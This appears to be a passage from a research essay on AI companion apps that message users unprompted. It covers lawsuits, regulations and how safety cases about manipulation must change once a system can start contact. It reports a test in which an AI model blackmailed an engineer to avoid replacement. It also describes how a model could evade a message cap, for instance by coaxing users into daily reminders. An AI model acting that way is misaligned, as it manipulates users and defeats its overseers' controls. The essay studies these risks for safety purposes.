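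Futurism could not see what triggered the email. The simplest explanation is an automatic reminder to people who have stopped using a character, and in that case no test of the model would have caught the problem. The failure was in the send gate, the check that decides whether a message goes out. Character.AI had announced in December 2024 that it was tightening its content filters and restricting which characters minors could use. The email still went out, even though the company had the account's stated age and the character was well known, with hundreds of thousands of chats.

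Character.AI did not answer the reporters' questions, but it deactivated the character soon after they contacted the company. It left the creator's profile online, with other characters based on the same shooting.

This was one email to one test account, opened by an adult journalist. It shows that Character.AI's system could send such a message to an account registered to a child. Finding out how many children received similar emails, and whether any returned to the app as a result, would require the company's records.

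### What the families alleged

Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14, after using the app for about ten months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and Garcia alleged that they drew him into sexual role-play and a dependence that badly harmed his sleep, schoolwork and mental health.

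Garcia's complaint does allege that the defendants emailed Sewell about the app "on multiple occasions", but it does so in the section on jurisdiction. A Florida court can hear a case against a California company only if the company has enough connection to Florida, and emailing people who live there helps to establish that. Garcia did not allege in that passage that the emails harmed Sewell.

A second passage comes closer to showing that an outbound message changed what Sewell did on the app. In January 2024 he received emails announcing a feature that gave the characters voices. Garcia alleged that he began using it almost immediately, but she did so "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but cannot yet prove. A footnote shows that she inferred this from his having received the emails, so the allegation can't also be evidence that the emails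 led him to use the feature.

None of the eleven counts in the complaint mentions emails or notifications. Garcia's lawyers proposed safer designs, including age limits, clearer warnings, parental controls and characters that seem less human, but they did not propose a limit on messages to absent users.

Much of what Garcia described suggests that Sewell returned to the app without being prompted. When his parents took his phone, he looked for old devices. He once borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and used it to open a new account. After his parents took the phone for the last time, he tried his mother's Kindle and her work computer. Notifications on a phone he didn't have could not have prompted this. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. Outbound messages may have little effect on someone so attached. They could still have mattered in the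 first weeks, before the habit formed, but the complaint has no information about which messages he opened then.

Garcia also alleged that the characters took the initiative during chats, and that one of them kept bringing up suicide after Sewell mentioned it. A model that does this in a chat might also do it in a notification. But Sewell had opened the chat himself, so the exchange is evidence about what the model wrote, not about what brought him there.

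Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what its chatbots write. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead, including claims about defects in the app's design. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish that any of them were true. It also did not decide whether emailing a user can be a design defect, since Garcia had not made that claim.

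Character.AI and Google settled with her in January 2026 (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The settlement ended her lawyers' chance to ask for a list of every email and notification that Sewell received, with the times at which he next opened the app.

Two Texas families sued in December 2024, with some of the same lawyers. Their complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), contains nearly the same sentence about emails, again to establish jurisdiction. One child, J.F., was a 17-year-old with autism. His mother alleged that characters turned him against his parents, encouraged him to hurt himself and suggested that killing them would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The other, B.R., was an 11-year-old girl who had started using the app at nine. Her mother alleged that she was exposed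 to sexual content there for almost two years.

Emails seem to have played a small part. An older child at a youth group showed the app to B.R. In September 2023 J.F.'s mother searched the texts, emails and notes on his phone for an explanation of his behaviour and found none. She learned about Character.AI that November, from a message in which he tried to persuade a younger sibling to download it. If the company's emails were in the inbox she searched, they did not stand out to her. But they might have arrived later or gone to another address, so her search does not refute the allegation.

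The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, sued in September 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) describes their case and, citing a report by the television programme *60 Minutes*, refers to sexually explicit chats "initiated by 10-20 Character AI chatbots". "Initiated" could mean that the characters sent her notifications, that they opened each chat with a greeting, which happens whenever a user picks a character that has one, or that they were the ones to make an existing chat sexual. Only the first would be an outbound message, and a summary of a television report isn't enough to establish which happened.

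The same summary includes a complaint that the app did not alert Juliana's parents or seek other help for her, although she mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times. A blanket ban on companion apps contacting anyone outside a chat would also prohibit such alerts.

The companies also agreed to settle the Texas and Colorado families' cases in January 2026. Both sides settle on the basis of cost and risk, so the settlements don't establish whether the companies did anything wrong. The complaints had cited the emails as a fact about jurisdiction, and the cases settled without anyone having tested it.

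### Kentucky and PolyBuzz

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on January 8, 2026. It was the first lawsuit by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state alleges that the company misled the public about the app's safety, exploited children's data and profited unfairly from both. It wants an injunction, penalties of $2,000 for each wilful violation and the company's gains from the alleged conduct. Character.AI replied that it would "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety", according to WKMS (2026), a Kentucky radio station.

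Outbound contact comes up once in the complaint's section on safety measures. Kentucky lists several changes that Character.AI announced in late 2024, then gives examples of interactions that should not have happened if the changes had worked. One example is an email of January 20, 2025, in which a reporter asked about a marketing email she had received from the company. The rest of the paragraph is redacted. The date and details match Futurism's story, so the marketing email is probably the Ribnikar one, although the outlet's name doesn't appear in the visible text.

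Kentucky uses the email as evidence that the company's safety measures for minors failed. Its objection is to the character the email promoted. The same objection would not apply to an email promoting a harmless cartoon character to the same 14-year-old, even if that email were just as effective at bringing a child back.

The earlier filing was redacted because part of the case rests on internal documents that Character.AI gave to the state's investigators and marked as confidential. Kentucky filed an unredacted version on October 7, 2026. The examples in Horwitz's Reuters report are all messages that chatbots wrote during conversations in 2025, including encouragement to self-harm and insults about a user's appearance. It is unclear how those conversations came about, and the filing does not give everyone's age. The report does not mention notifications or emails from the company to users.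 Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, though it has said that it prioritises users' safety. A Google spokesman said that Google had no role in developing the products.

Kentucky's case is still the most likely of these to produce evidence about unprompted messages, because the state has already obtained company documents and a settlement with a family doesn't end the state's case. But the state would first have to include those messages in the wrongdoing it alleges.

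Plaintiffs have made that argument about other products. In February 2026 the Scott Circuit Court (2026), also in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a case against a video platform. The complaint challenges push notifications, autoplay, endless scrolling and personalised recommendations as features that may contribute to compulsive use. Lawyers in the companion-app cases have had less reason to use this argument, because a transcript in which a character encourages a child to self-harm is shocking on its own. A claim about notifications needs data on when messages arrived and what the child did next, and only the company has that data.

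In Los Angeles, the family of a nine-year-old girl is suing Google and the developer of PolyBuzz, the app with the highest share of manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' tests. According to KTVU's *Google, PolyBuzz sued over alleged abuse of nine-year-old girl*, the family alleges that a targeted YouTube advertisement led her to the app while she was looking for a friend. She told it at once that she was under 13, and over the following days it allegedly engaged her in violent and sexually explicit role-play. The family also alleges that PolyBuzz and Google earned money from banner advertisements while she used the app, and that PolyBuzz urged her to buy tokens and a subscription.

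The advertisement reached her before she had ever used PolyBuzz, so it recruited a new user rather than bringing back an absent one. KTVU based its account on the law firm's press release, which is one side's summary, and reported no reply from either company. The account mentions no notifications, but the app could have sent some during the several days of chats, and its logs would show whether it did.

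| Case | Outbound contact alleged | Use made of it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia (Florida) | Several emails, including some about a voice feature | Jurisdiction, and to suggest that Sewell used the feature | Settled, January 2026 |
| Texas families | Several emails to each child | Jurisdiction | Settled, January 2026 |
| Peralta (Colorado), as Kentucky describes it | Unclear; characters "initiated" chats | Part of an account of sexual content | Settled, January 2026 |
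| Kentucky | One marketing email to a reporter | To show that safety measures failed | Continuing |
| PolyBuzz (California), as KTVU describes it | None; an advertisement before first use | To show how the girl found the app | No ruling reported |

### What regulators have asked

In January 2025 three advocacy groups complained about Replika to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They mainly alleged that its maker advertised it deceptively and designed it to make people emotionally dependent. Anyone can file such a complaint, which is a request for the agency to investigate and has no legal force of its own.

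The Commission can also demand information without accusing anyone. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into the effects of AI chatbots on children and sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the inquiry as a sign that federal enforcement may follow. The topics it announced included how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The announcement did not single out notifications, but an honest answer about engagement would probably have to cover them, because apps ordinarily use re-engagement messages to keep users.

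State officials have focused on what chatbots write. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to strengthen safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs, according to Bloomberg Government. A friendly, accurate message would raise neither concern, even if a chatbot sent it ten times a day.

### What the laws cover

In October 2024, Character.AI responded to criticism by adding, among other changes, a notice for users who had spent an hour on the app. Legislators have mostly taken the same approach, regulating session length. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. The table compares these laws with a bill from Washington State, the European Union's AI Act and draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025.

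| Rule | What it requires or bans | Messages to someone who has left |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | For known minors, reminders to take a break "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions" | No limit |
| New York's companion law | A notice that the user is not talking to a human, when an interaction begins and every three hours while it continues | No limit |
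| Washington's House Bill 2225, as introduced in January 2026 | Reasonable measures to keep chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors | Covers "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship" |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort behaviour and are likely to cause "significant harm" | Not mentioned; a message could break the rule if it met the whole test |
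| China's draft rules | A reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and an easy way out of emotional companionship services | No limit in either provision |

A reminder every three hours does little to limit repeated contact. Character.AI claimed in 2023 that its users spent an average of two hours a day on the app, according to The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025). Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would not see the reminder. A teenager whom an app brought back for six half-hour conversations in a day would not see it either, because no single conversation would last three hours.

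An early version of SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". This would probably have covered many check-in messages, but legislators removed it before passing the bill. Companies' remaining duties include telling people that a chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably think it is human, and having a procedure for conversations about suicide. People injured by a violation can sue, and the PolyBuzz family has brought a claim under the law. Their main complaint about compliance is that PolyBuzz failed to display required warnings, so the case may clarify those duties without addressing unprompted messages.

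New York's law refers to unprompted behaviour only in its definition of an AI companion, which includes asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions". The message "Are you two talking again?" would seem to qualify. The law allows such questions if the company gives the required notices and has a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Feng and colleagues' interviews suggest that such notices may do little to reduce a message's effect on users.

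The Washington bill comes closest to a rule about check-in messages, but its wording leaves gaps that a company could use. It concerns returning "for emotional support or companionship", so a notification about a daily reward or a new story might fall outside it. It also protects only minors, so a company has to know which users are minors. Kentucky alleges that children still get past Character.AI's age checks by entering a false date of birth. The Ribnikar email would have been an easier case, because the age given for that account was 14.

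The EU's ban applies to adults as well, and it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting someone's behaviour, even if that was not the objective. So it could apply to a bandit algorithm that has learned to send guilt-inducing messages because they get replies. But a court would have to decide whether the algorithm's techniques are "purposefully" manipulative. It would also need evidence that the messages impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, led to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and caused or were likely to cause significant harm. One notification would rarely meet all these conditions, and although a series might, proving it would require data on sustained influence that researchers don't yet have.

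Some states have regulated notifications directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a 2024 law about social media, bars platforms from sending minors notifications about an addictive feed between midnight and six in the morning without a parent's consent. California passed a similar limit the same year that also covered school hours, but a federal judge blocked it at the end of 2024 on free speech grounds. Both laws are about feeds of posts, so they probably would not cover an app that offers only private chats with a character. A state that wrote the same rule for companion apps could expect the same legal challenge.

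Older marketing laws cover some of the messages that newer laws don't. In the United States, companies that send commercial email must let people opt out and not use misleading subject lines. European law generally requires consent first, with an exception for a company's own customers. The American rule doesn't apply to push notifications, and a company could argue that a companion's "thinking of you" message is part of the service, not an advertisement for it.

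Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister had written "please don't write" before she closed the app. If the app then sent an email that counted as marketing, those older laws might protect her, but only if she had opted out through the unsubscribe link or another method the law recognises. For a push notification, she would have to rely on the companion rules. Of the five, China's draft comes closest to her request because it would require the service to let her leave when she asked, but that provision is about ending a conversation. California's and New York's laws would let the app write to her again on Wednesday.

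## What must an inability claim rule out once the system can start contact?

An inability claim about manipulation is easiest to write for a chatbot that only answers. It might read:

> In any conversation that a user starts, this model cannot manipulate the user into a harmful belief or action, even if it tries as hard as it can and nothing restrains it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument of this kind for a system that many people use in an open-ended way. In that setting users start the conversation, so a matching test would begin with a participant typing a message.

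The claim also depends on premises that a developer is unlikely to think of writing down. The user chooses when to talk and what about, and can end contact by leaving. Because nothing happens until the user opens the app, the user also limits how many attempts the model gets. When the woman who quarrelled with her sister closes the app on Monday, a model that only answers can do nothing more until she returns, however good it is at manipulation. The product provides that protection, and it would be the same with any model.

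The premises hold only roughly, even for this chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion can delay someone's exit by a minute or more, a model can change the subject, and some people open a chatbot several times a day. But the woman can still close the app, and then only she can start another conversation.

Clymer and colleagues describe a standard inability argument in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, looks for ways the system could cause harm. The developer must then show that the red team was "sufficiently competitive" with the system at finding those ways. A red team that gets one conversation with each participant isn't competitive with an app that can write to the same person every week for a year, though it may be competitive with a chatbot that only answers.

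### The claim restated

The premises fail to different degrees depending on who chose the occasion for a message.

| Premise | Reminder set by the user | Check-in triggered by code | Message chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving ends contact | Fails, but the user can delete the task | Fails; leaving starts the countdown | Fails |
| The user picks the moment | Holds for a fixed time, less so for a task that watches for changes | Fails; the company picks it | Fails; the model picks it |
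| The user picks the topic | Mostly holds, though the model writes the words | Fails; the company or the model picks it | Fails; the model picks it |
| The user limits the number of attempts | Holds; the user sets the schedule | Fails; the company's rules set the limit | Fails; the timer and any cap set the limit |

For reminders, the claim needs only a small addition:

> In any conversation that a user starts, and in all the messages from tasks that the user created, this model cannot manipulate the user into a harmful belief or action, even if it tries as hard as it can and nothing restrains it.

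An inability claim has to cover all of the system's messages taken together. A user who asks for a daily news summary gets 365 messages a year on a subject they chose, but the model picks the stories. The claim therefore has to rule out a gradual slant that no single summary would reveal.

Code-triggered check-ins need a claim about a period of time, because the company's rules can produce a long series of messages:

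> Over a year of use, this model cannot manipulate the user into a harmful belief or action through any series of conversations and messages that the company's rules can produce, even if it tries as hard as it can and the user is trying to stay away.

The claim needs some end date, though the year is only an example. Clymer and colleagues call the period up to that date the deployment window and say that extending it should require a new assessment, as with certificates in other industries.

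If the model chooses when to write, the claim has to cover that choice as well:

> Over a year of use, this model cannot manipulate the user into a harmful belief or action, even if it tries as hard as it can, chooses when to write, what about and how often, and uses everything it remembers about the user.

OpenClaw's default heartbeat runs every 30 minutes, which gives a model 17,520 chances a year to send a message. It could stay silent at nearly all of them and write to the woman on the Friday before she sees her sister. A test in which researchers fix the time of every message can't show whether the model is good at picking such moments.

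Some official definitions of manipulation already go beyond a single conversation. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially "over the course of interactions". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, mentions manipulation through "multi-turn interactions", but that phrase could describe one long chat. The code is also concerned with the manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it would not cover a companion that makes one lonely user feel guilty unless the same thing happened to a great many people.

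### A one-in-a-thousand chance, repeated

Dassanayake and colleagues give an example in which a direct inability claim requires evaluators to be 99% confident that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of its attempts at each task in the test. If evaluators saw no successes, they would need about 4,600 independent attempts at a task to be that confident, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would fail that many times in a row about 1% of the time.

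The threshold applies to a single attempt. If each attempt on the same person independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. A model that barely meets the threshold could therefore be more likely than not to manipulate someone after enough attempts.

An attempt here means something like a test task, usually a conversation, so a notification that nobody opens hardly counts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an app that writes every day and gets an answer 4% of the time starts about 15 conversations a year, for a total chance of 1.5%. Someone who opens a chatbot every day without any prompting gives it 365 attempts, for a total chance of 31%. The problem therefore exists even without outbound messages. But the daily user chose to have those conversations, whereas a company can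 raise the number for the other user by changing a setting.

Clymer and colleagues also use 0.1% as an example, but as the acceptable chance of a catastrophe over the whole deployment window. Although manipulating one person isn't a catastrophe in their sense, applying the same limit to one user's whole year shows how much the choice of unit matters. To keep the total chance of success over 100 independent attempts below 0.1%, the rate per attempt must be about 0.001%. Evaluators who saw no successes would need about 460,000 attempts to show a rate that low with 99% confidence. By comparison, the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants altogether.

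Real attempts on the same person aren't independent, and the total depends heavily on how they are related. In each row of the table, the first attempt succeeds with 0.1% of people.

| Assumption | Total after 100 attempts | Total after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent, with the same chance | 9.5% | 63% |
| One person in 1,000 always gives in, and nobody else ever does | 0.1% | 0.1% |
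| The chance falls by 1% (of itself) with each attempt | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| The chance rises by 1% (of itself) with each attempt | 16% | 100% |

The second row describes an app that manipulates its most vulnerable users at the first attempt, which would be 10,000 people out of ten million users, so it is less reassuring than it looks. A falling chance could mean that people learn to recognise deception, and a rising one could mean that the system learns what each person responds to. The chance can't keep rising forever in practice, and the 100% in the last cell mostly shows that it is dangerous for a test to leave out a small, steady gain.

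If evaluators know only that the average rate stays at 0.1% per attempt, the total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% after 100 attempts, and from 0.1% to 100% after 1,000. Assuming that attempts are independent could therefore make the estimate too high or too low. The assumption is a guess about how people and the system behave over time, and a developer who uses it needs evidence from repeated contact with the same people.

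The arithmetic also counts every attempt as either a success or a failure, but a failed attempt may still leave someone a little closer to giving in, which would make the next one easier.

### Objections

An experiment that finds no effect from one conversation shows only that any average effect was too small for it to detect, so a developer can't conclude from it that a thousand conversations have no effect. Suppose a test misses an effect of half a point on a 100-point scale. If each such effect halves every 14 days, a conversation every two days would produce a total effect of about five points. An average of zero can also hide changes in opposite directions among different people. And a first conversation with a stranger is poor evidence about the fortieth, when the model may remember the user and have chosen when to start the conversation.

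Goemans and colleagues address a similar gap in their template for a safety case about cyberattacks. A full safety case splits the overall risk into kinds, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so it also needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, that individually acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable total. A developer who splits the risk by conversation needs the same claim. It may be easy to support when contact is rare, such as once a month, because most of a conversation's effect could fade before the next one.

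The second objection is that people mute or delete apps that pester them, and JOOL's developers sent fewer messages to inactive users for this reason. This does limit clumsy messages. But an inability claim assumes a model that tries as hard as it can to manipulate, and such a model would have no reason to pester anyone when it could write rarely and pleasantly. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the line that kept people longest didn't make them more inclined to quit the app. The people who leave are also likely to be those the messages affect least, so their leaving does little to protect the users most at risk. The objection is stronger when a fixed rule sends everyone the same nagging text, and a company could support it with records of who muted the app and how attached they were.

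When a user asks for a reminder, their consent restores some of the missing premises, but only for what they agreed to. *Why Bother Me Again?* includes a sensible version of this limit in its instructions to models: "Outreach is not permission to do unrelated work." By that standard, a reminder to take a tablet at nine can mention the tablet but not the user's sister.

The request also has to come from the user. If a companion asks, "Shall I check on you tomorrow night?" and the user taps "yes", the settings menu will list the task as the user's, although the model proposed it. One person Feng and colleagues interviewed deleted much of her companion's system prompt at its suggestion, so a model could plausibly talk someone into a daily check-in. Users may also stop wanting messages they once requested. Someone who asked in January for a daily message about job applications may find it oppressive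 by June. A claim that relies on consent would be stronger if it counted only tasks that users had proposed themselves and recently confirmed.

The last objection is that the product influences people, not the model. The company sets how long a user must be silent before the app sends a message, a bandit algorithm selects the message, and the model only supplies some of the text. This is sometimes true. If an app sends "We miss you!" from a template, a claim that the model can't manipulate people may be correct but have no bearing on the app's safety. In that case, the company can't offer the claim as a reason to trust the app.

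When the model does write the messages, it is less convincing to separate the model from the product. Clymer and colleagues begin a safety case by defining the whole system, which includes ordinary software and people as well as AI models. The European code applies to models, not to systems built with them, but its introduction asks developers to consider "other software into which the model may be integrated" as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The code also lists access to tools, the degree of human oversight and the number of users as possible sources of risk. Without some rule like this, the company that trained the model could blame the app's timer, and the company that made the app could cite the model's test results.

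### Which limits could support the claim?

A company can restore some of the missing premises by limiting contact.

| Limit | What it restores | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on messages | A maximum number of attempts that the system can start | Long conversations after each message, and any that the user starts |
| Stopping after silence | Leaving ends contact, after a delay | People who answer, if each answer restarts the count |
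| Quiet hours | Some protection at times when people may be tired or alone | Just as many messages at other times |
| Fixed wording | The model can't tailor the message or choose its topic | Manipulative wording by the company, and the conversation that follows |
| User-only scheduling | The user picks the moment and the topic | Tasks that the model suggests, and slanted content within a task |

A cap on unprompted messages is the easiest limit to use in a calculation. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is just under 1%. But the cap doesn't limit conversations that users start, so it doesn't protect someone who opens the app every evening without being prompted.

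Stopping after silence mostly protects people who have lost interest and does least for those who answer every time. Under Lita's rule about three unanswered messages, a single reply restarted the count. Quiet hours are probably the weakest of the five, since software can hold a message overnight and deliver it at breakfast. They also tend to have exceptions. Ikeda and Ishikawa set Lita's brake to block late-night messages that had "no urgency", and a manipulative model could make almost anything sound urgent.

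Fixed wording and user-only scheduling do more to support an inability claim, because the model no longer decides what to say or when to send it. With a cap on messages as well, the system is almost like a chatbot that only answers, except that the company now guarantees limits that used to follow from the design.

A limit that exists only in the model's prompt cannot support the claim, because the claim has to hold even for a model that is trying to manipulate people, and such a model could ignore the instruction.

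*Why Bother Me Again?* also suggests a way to find out how much a limit changes what users receive. At the benchmark's lowest setting for unprompted contact, the software blocks every message, but the model still has to write the exact text it would have sent, and the benchmark keeps that text for audit. A company that kept a similar record could see what its users would have received without the limit. If the blocked messages were full of guilt and flattery, the company's claim that its model cannot manipulate people would depend on the block.

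If a model is unable to manipulate people only because the app limits it to one unprompted message a week, the developer is making a control argument, which relies on safeguards rather than on the model's own inability. A developer can tell which kind of claim it is making by imagining the app without the limit. If the model still couldn't manipulate anyone with unlimited messages, the inability claim stands and the limit is an extra precaution.

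A missing feature is harder to classify, because a chatbot with no code for starting contact has no cap to remove. Clymer and colleagues want an inability argument to hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction, and in that case anyone could add a timer that prompts the model to send messages. By that standard, the claim at the start of this discussion, about conversations that a user starts, was never a pure inability claim. The standard seems stricter than necessary for a company that runs the model only on its own servers and sells only a chatbot that replies, since that company controls whether a timer exists. The company should still include "this product cannot start contact" as a condition of the claim, so that somebody notices when it stops being true.

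The label matters because a control argument also requires the developer to show that the model can't get around the limit. Under a cap of one message a week, a companion could ask the user during a chat to set up a daily reminder, or end the chat by promising to reveal something tomorrow evening. In the second case, the user comes back without a notification, so the cap never applies.

OpenAI has largely chosen safeguards over inability for this risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and suggests that system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, may address the risk better than testing the model beforehand. The framework is mainly concerned with influence operations and election interference, so it doesn't directly address companions or check-ins. But its reasoning fits them fairly well, because many of the relevant facts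 about an outbound message arise only after release. Monitoring would have to follow the series of messages each person receives, because a check on one message at a time would pass "Are you two talking again?" every time it was sent.

### What would void the claim later?

A claim can be true when a company makes it and false a month later, even if the model hasn't changed. The European code asks developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold, and OpenAI says it documents such conditions. For a claim about manipulation, the text might be:

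> This claim no longer applies if anything other than a user-created task can message the user, or if the model becomes able to create or change such tasks.

The code requires developers to update their report on a model if its "affordances", meaning what its setting allows it to do, change enough to undermine the justification. A new feature is the obvious example, as when OpenAI added texting to its dots. The same requirement applies to a material change in how other software uses the model. If a developer deliberately changes the model itself, the update must be complete before release. Otherwise it can follow within a reasonable time.

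It isn't clear which of these deadlines would apply to a timer. The code treats a model with access to different tools as a different version, so adding a tool for sending messages might count as a change to the model. A timer that runs the model after two days of silence looks more like a change to the surrounding software. If so, the company could send messages for some time before revising its report, although users would notice no difference between the two designs.

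Company reviews can have the same gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Reviews at those points alone would miss a timer added after release that lets the app message users first.

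A **changed default** is easier to overlook because the feature already exists. Psycheros has a mode, off by default, that prompts the companion to write first-person notes about the passing of time while the user is away. A few enthusiasts might turn on something like this, and their experience would be weak evidence of what happens if a company turns it on for everybody. The code would hardly change, but the feature would reach a larger group of people who didn't ask for it, many of whom won't know it exists.

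Some systems also change without an update. The companion pulse keeps records of itself, the user and their relationship. Feng and colleagues found that it prompts the model to revise any record that has stayed the same for 30 days, and emphasizes growth more after 90 days. A four-week test would end just before the first of those prompts. Clymer and colleagues anticipate this kind of change by including in their inability argument a claim that the system will remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it during the deployment window.

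An outside developer can invalidate the claim without telling the company that made it. Many companies let other developers use their models through a programming interface, which accepts text and returns the model's reply. A timer on the developer's own computer can send a request every half-hour, and each request may look much like one from a person typing. The timer need not be hard to build. Yang describes an open-source library, ProactiveAgent, that lets a model choose how long to wait before it next runs, then runs it and has it decide whether to write.

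The company could forbid such timers in its terms of service, but that would add another premise. Clymer and colleagues say that developers must justify such assumptions, including that customers will follow the terms. Under the European code, developers need to record how other software uses their models only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The experts who led the drafting also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The maker of a small companion app would normally not be one of them, although it may be the only party that knows about the timer.

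One way to prepare for such changes is to leave a margin. When testing for the skills that manipulation requires, Dassanayake and colleagues recommend a margin for tools and software that developers add after release. For repeated contact, the margin would have to be large. If a timer could add 100 independent conversations a year, a rate measured in single conversations would need to be about 100 times lower than the yearly limit.

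If anyone can download a model's weights, the company can't rely on terms of service or on switching the model off. Goemans and colleagues point out that people can copy and redistribute such a model, so its safety case needs more foresight. Anyone claiming that the model can't manipulate people has to assume from the start that somebody will connect it to a timer so that it can message people unprompted.

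## How could such a claim be tested?

The manipulation tests that developers have published mostly cover a single conversation. Testing a claim about an app that can write to people for months requires following the same people over weeks and comparing them with a group that gets no messages.

### What developers measure now

Google has published the most detail. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the threshold for harmful manipulation as exploratory and limits it to severe harm in high-stakes settings. Google accepts the risk from a model that stays below all its thresholds, arguing that such a model lacks the necessary capabilities. This is an inability argument, but Google asks for a safety case only once a model has reached a critical threshold, so it can release a model below that threshold without one.

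Google tries to test models with the kinds of software that people are likely to build around them, which could include a timer. But it repeats the full assessment only when a later version of the model is materially more capable. A new notification feature in an app that uses the same model probably wouldn't trigger another full assessment, although monitoring after release might lead Google to look again.

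Google's evidence comes from human studies of the kind that Akbulut and colleagues describe. Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some then had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, while others read cards that favoured one side. They then rated their view again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus to try the supplement. Each study took place in one sitting, so the model had no earlier conversations to remember and no way to contact anyone later. The researchers barred participants in the policy studies from leaving the browser window, because the charities in the task were invented and people might have looked them up. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that participants in those studies could not close the chat the way the woman in the Wednesday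 example did.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model was more effective at manipulating people than non-AI material, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The model also stayed below the alert threshold, a warning level that Google sets lower than the actual threshold. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's list of the thresholds it could not rule out for that newer model, which does not include manipulation.

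Google DeepMind's five-day trial, *Tailored to you*, included memory, but participants came back because the researchers reminded them. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in DeepMind's controlled studies does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. DeepMind plans to study next how agentic capabilities affect manipulation, which could bring its tests closer to products that act between conversations. Akbulut's team list companionship and romance among the settings that may still need testing.

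According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop checking models for persuasion and manipulation before release and to monitor for manipulation afterwards. Monitoring can cover months of real use, including memory and unprompted messages, but logs alone provide no comparison with users who got no such messages.

Dassanayake and colleagues describe two of Anthropic's tests. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments that were about as persuasive as ones written by people. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. The first test measured the effect of single arguments, and the second targeted no real person. Neither followed anyone over several days. Both are much older than Anthropic's current models, so they are weak evidence of how the company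 tests for manipulation today.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, outside testers Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models from the three companies to persuade people of harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A refusal supports the argument that a model is trustworthy but doesn't show that it is unable to manipulate people, since a model that declines to persuade might be very good at it.

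The European code of practice lets developers design their own manipulation tests. It doesn't call for trials that last several days or allow the system to message the user first. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, so a developer can't rule it out just by counting manipulative sentences.

### What a test of text can show

Counting such sentences still takes much less work than studying people, and the largest recent effort covers attempts to keep users talking. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design code for social AI, written with help from psychologists and safety practitioners. One rule concerns engagement hooks, meaning any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Examples include cliffhangers and telling users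 that the AI is always available. Other rules cover flattery, claims to have feelings, and offering the AI as a replacement for human company.

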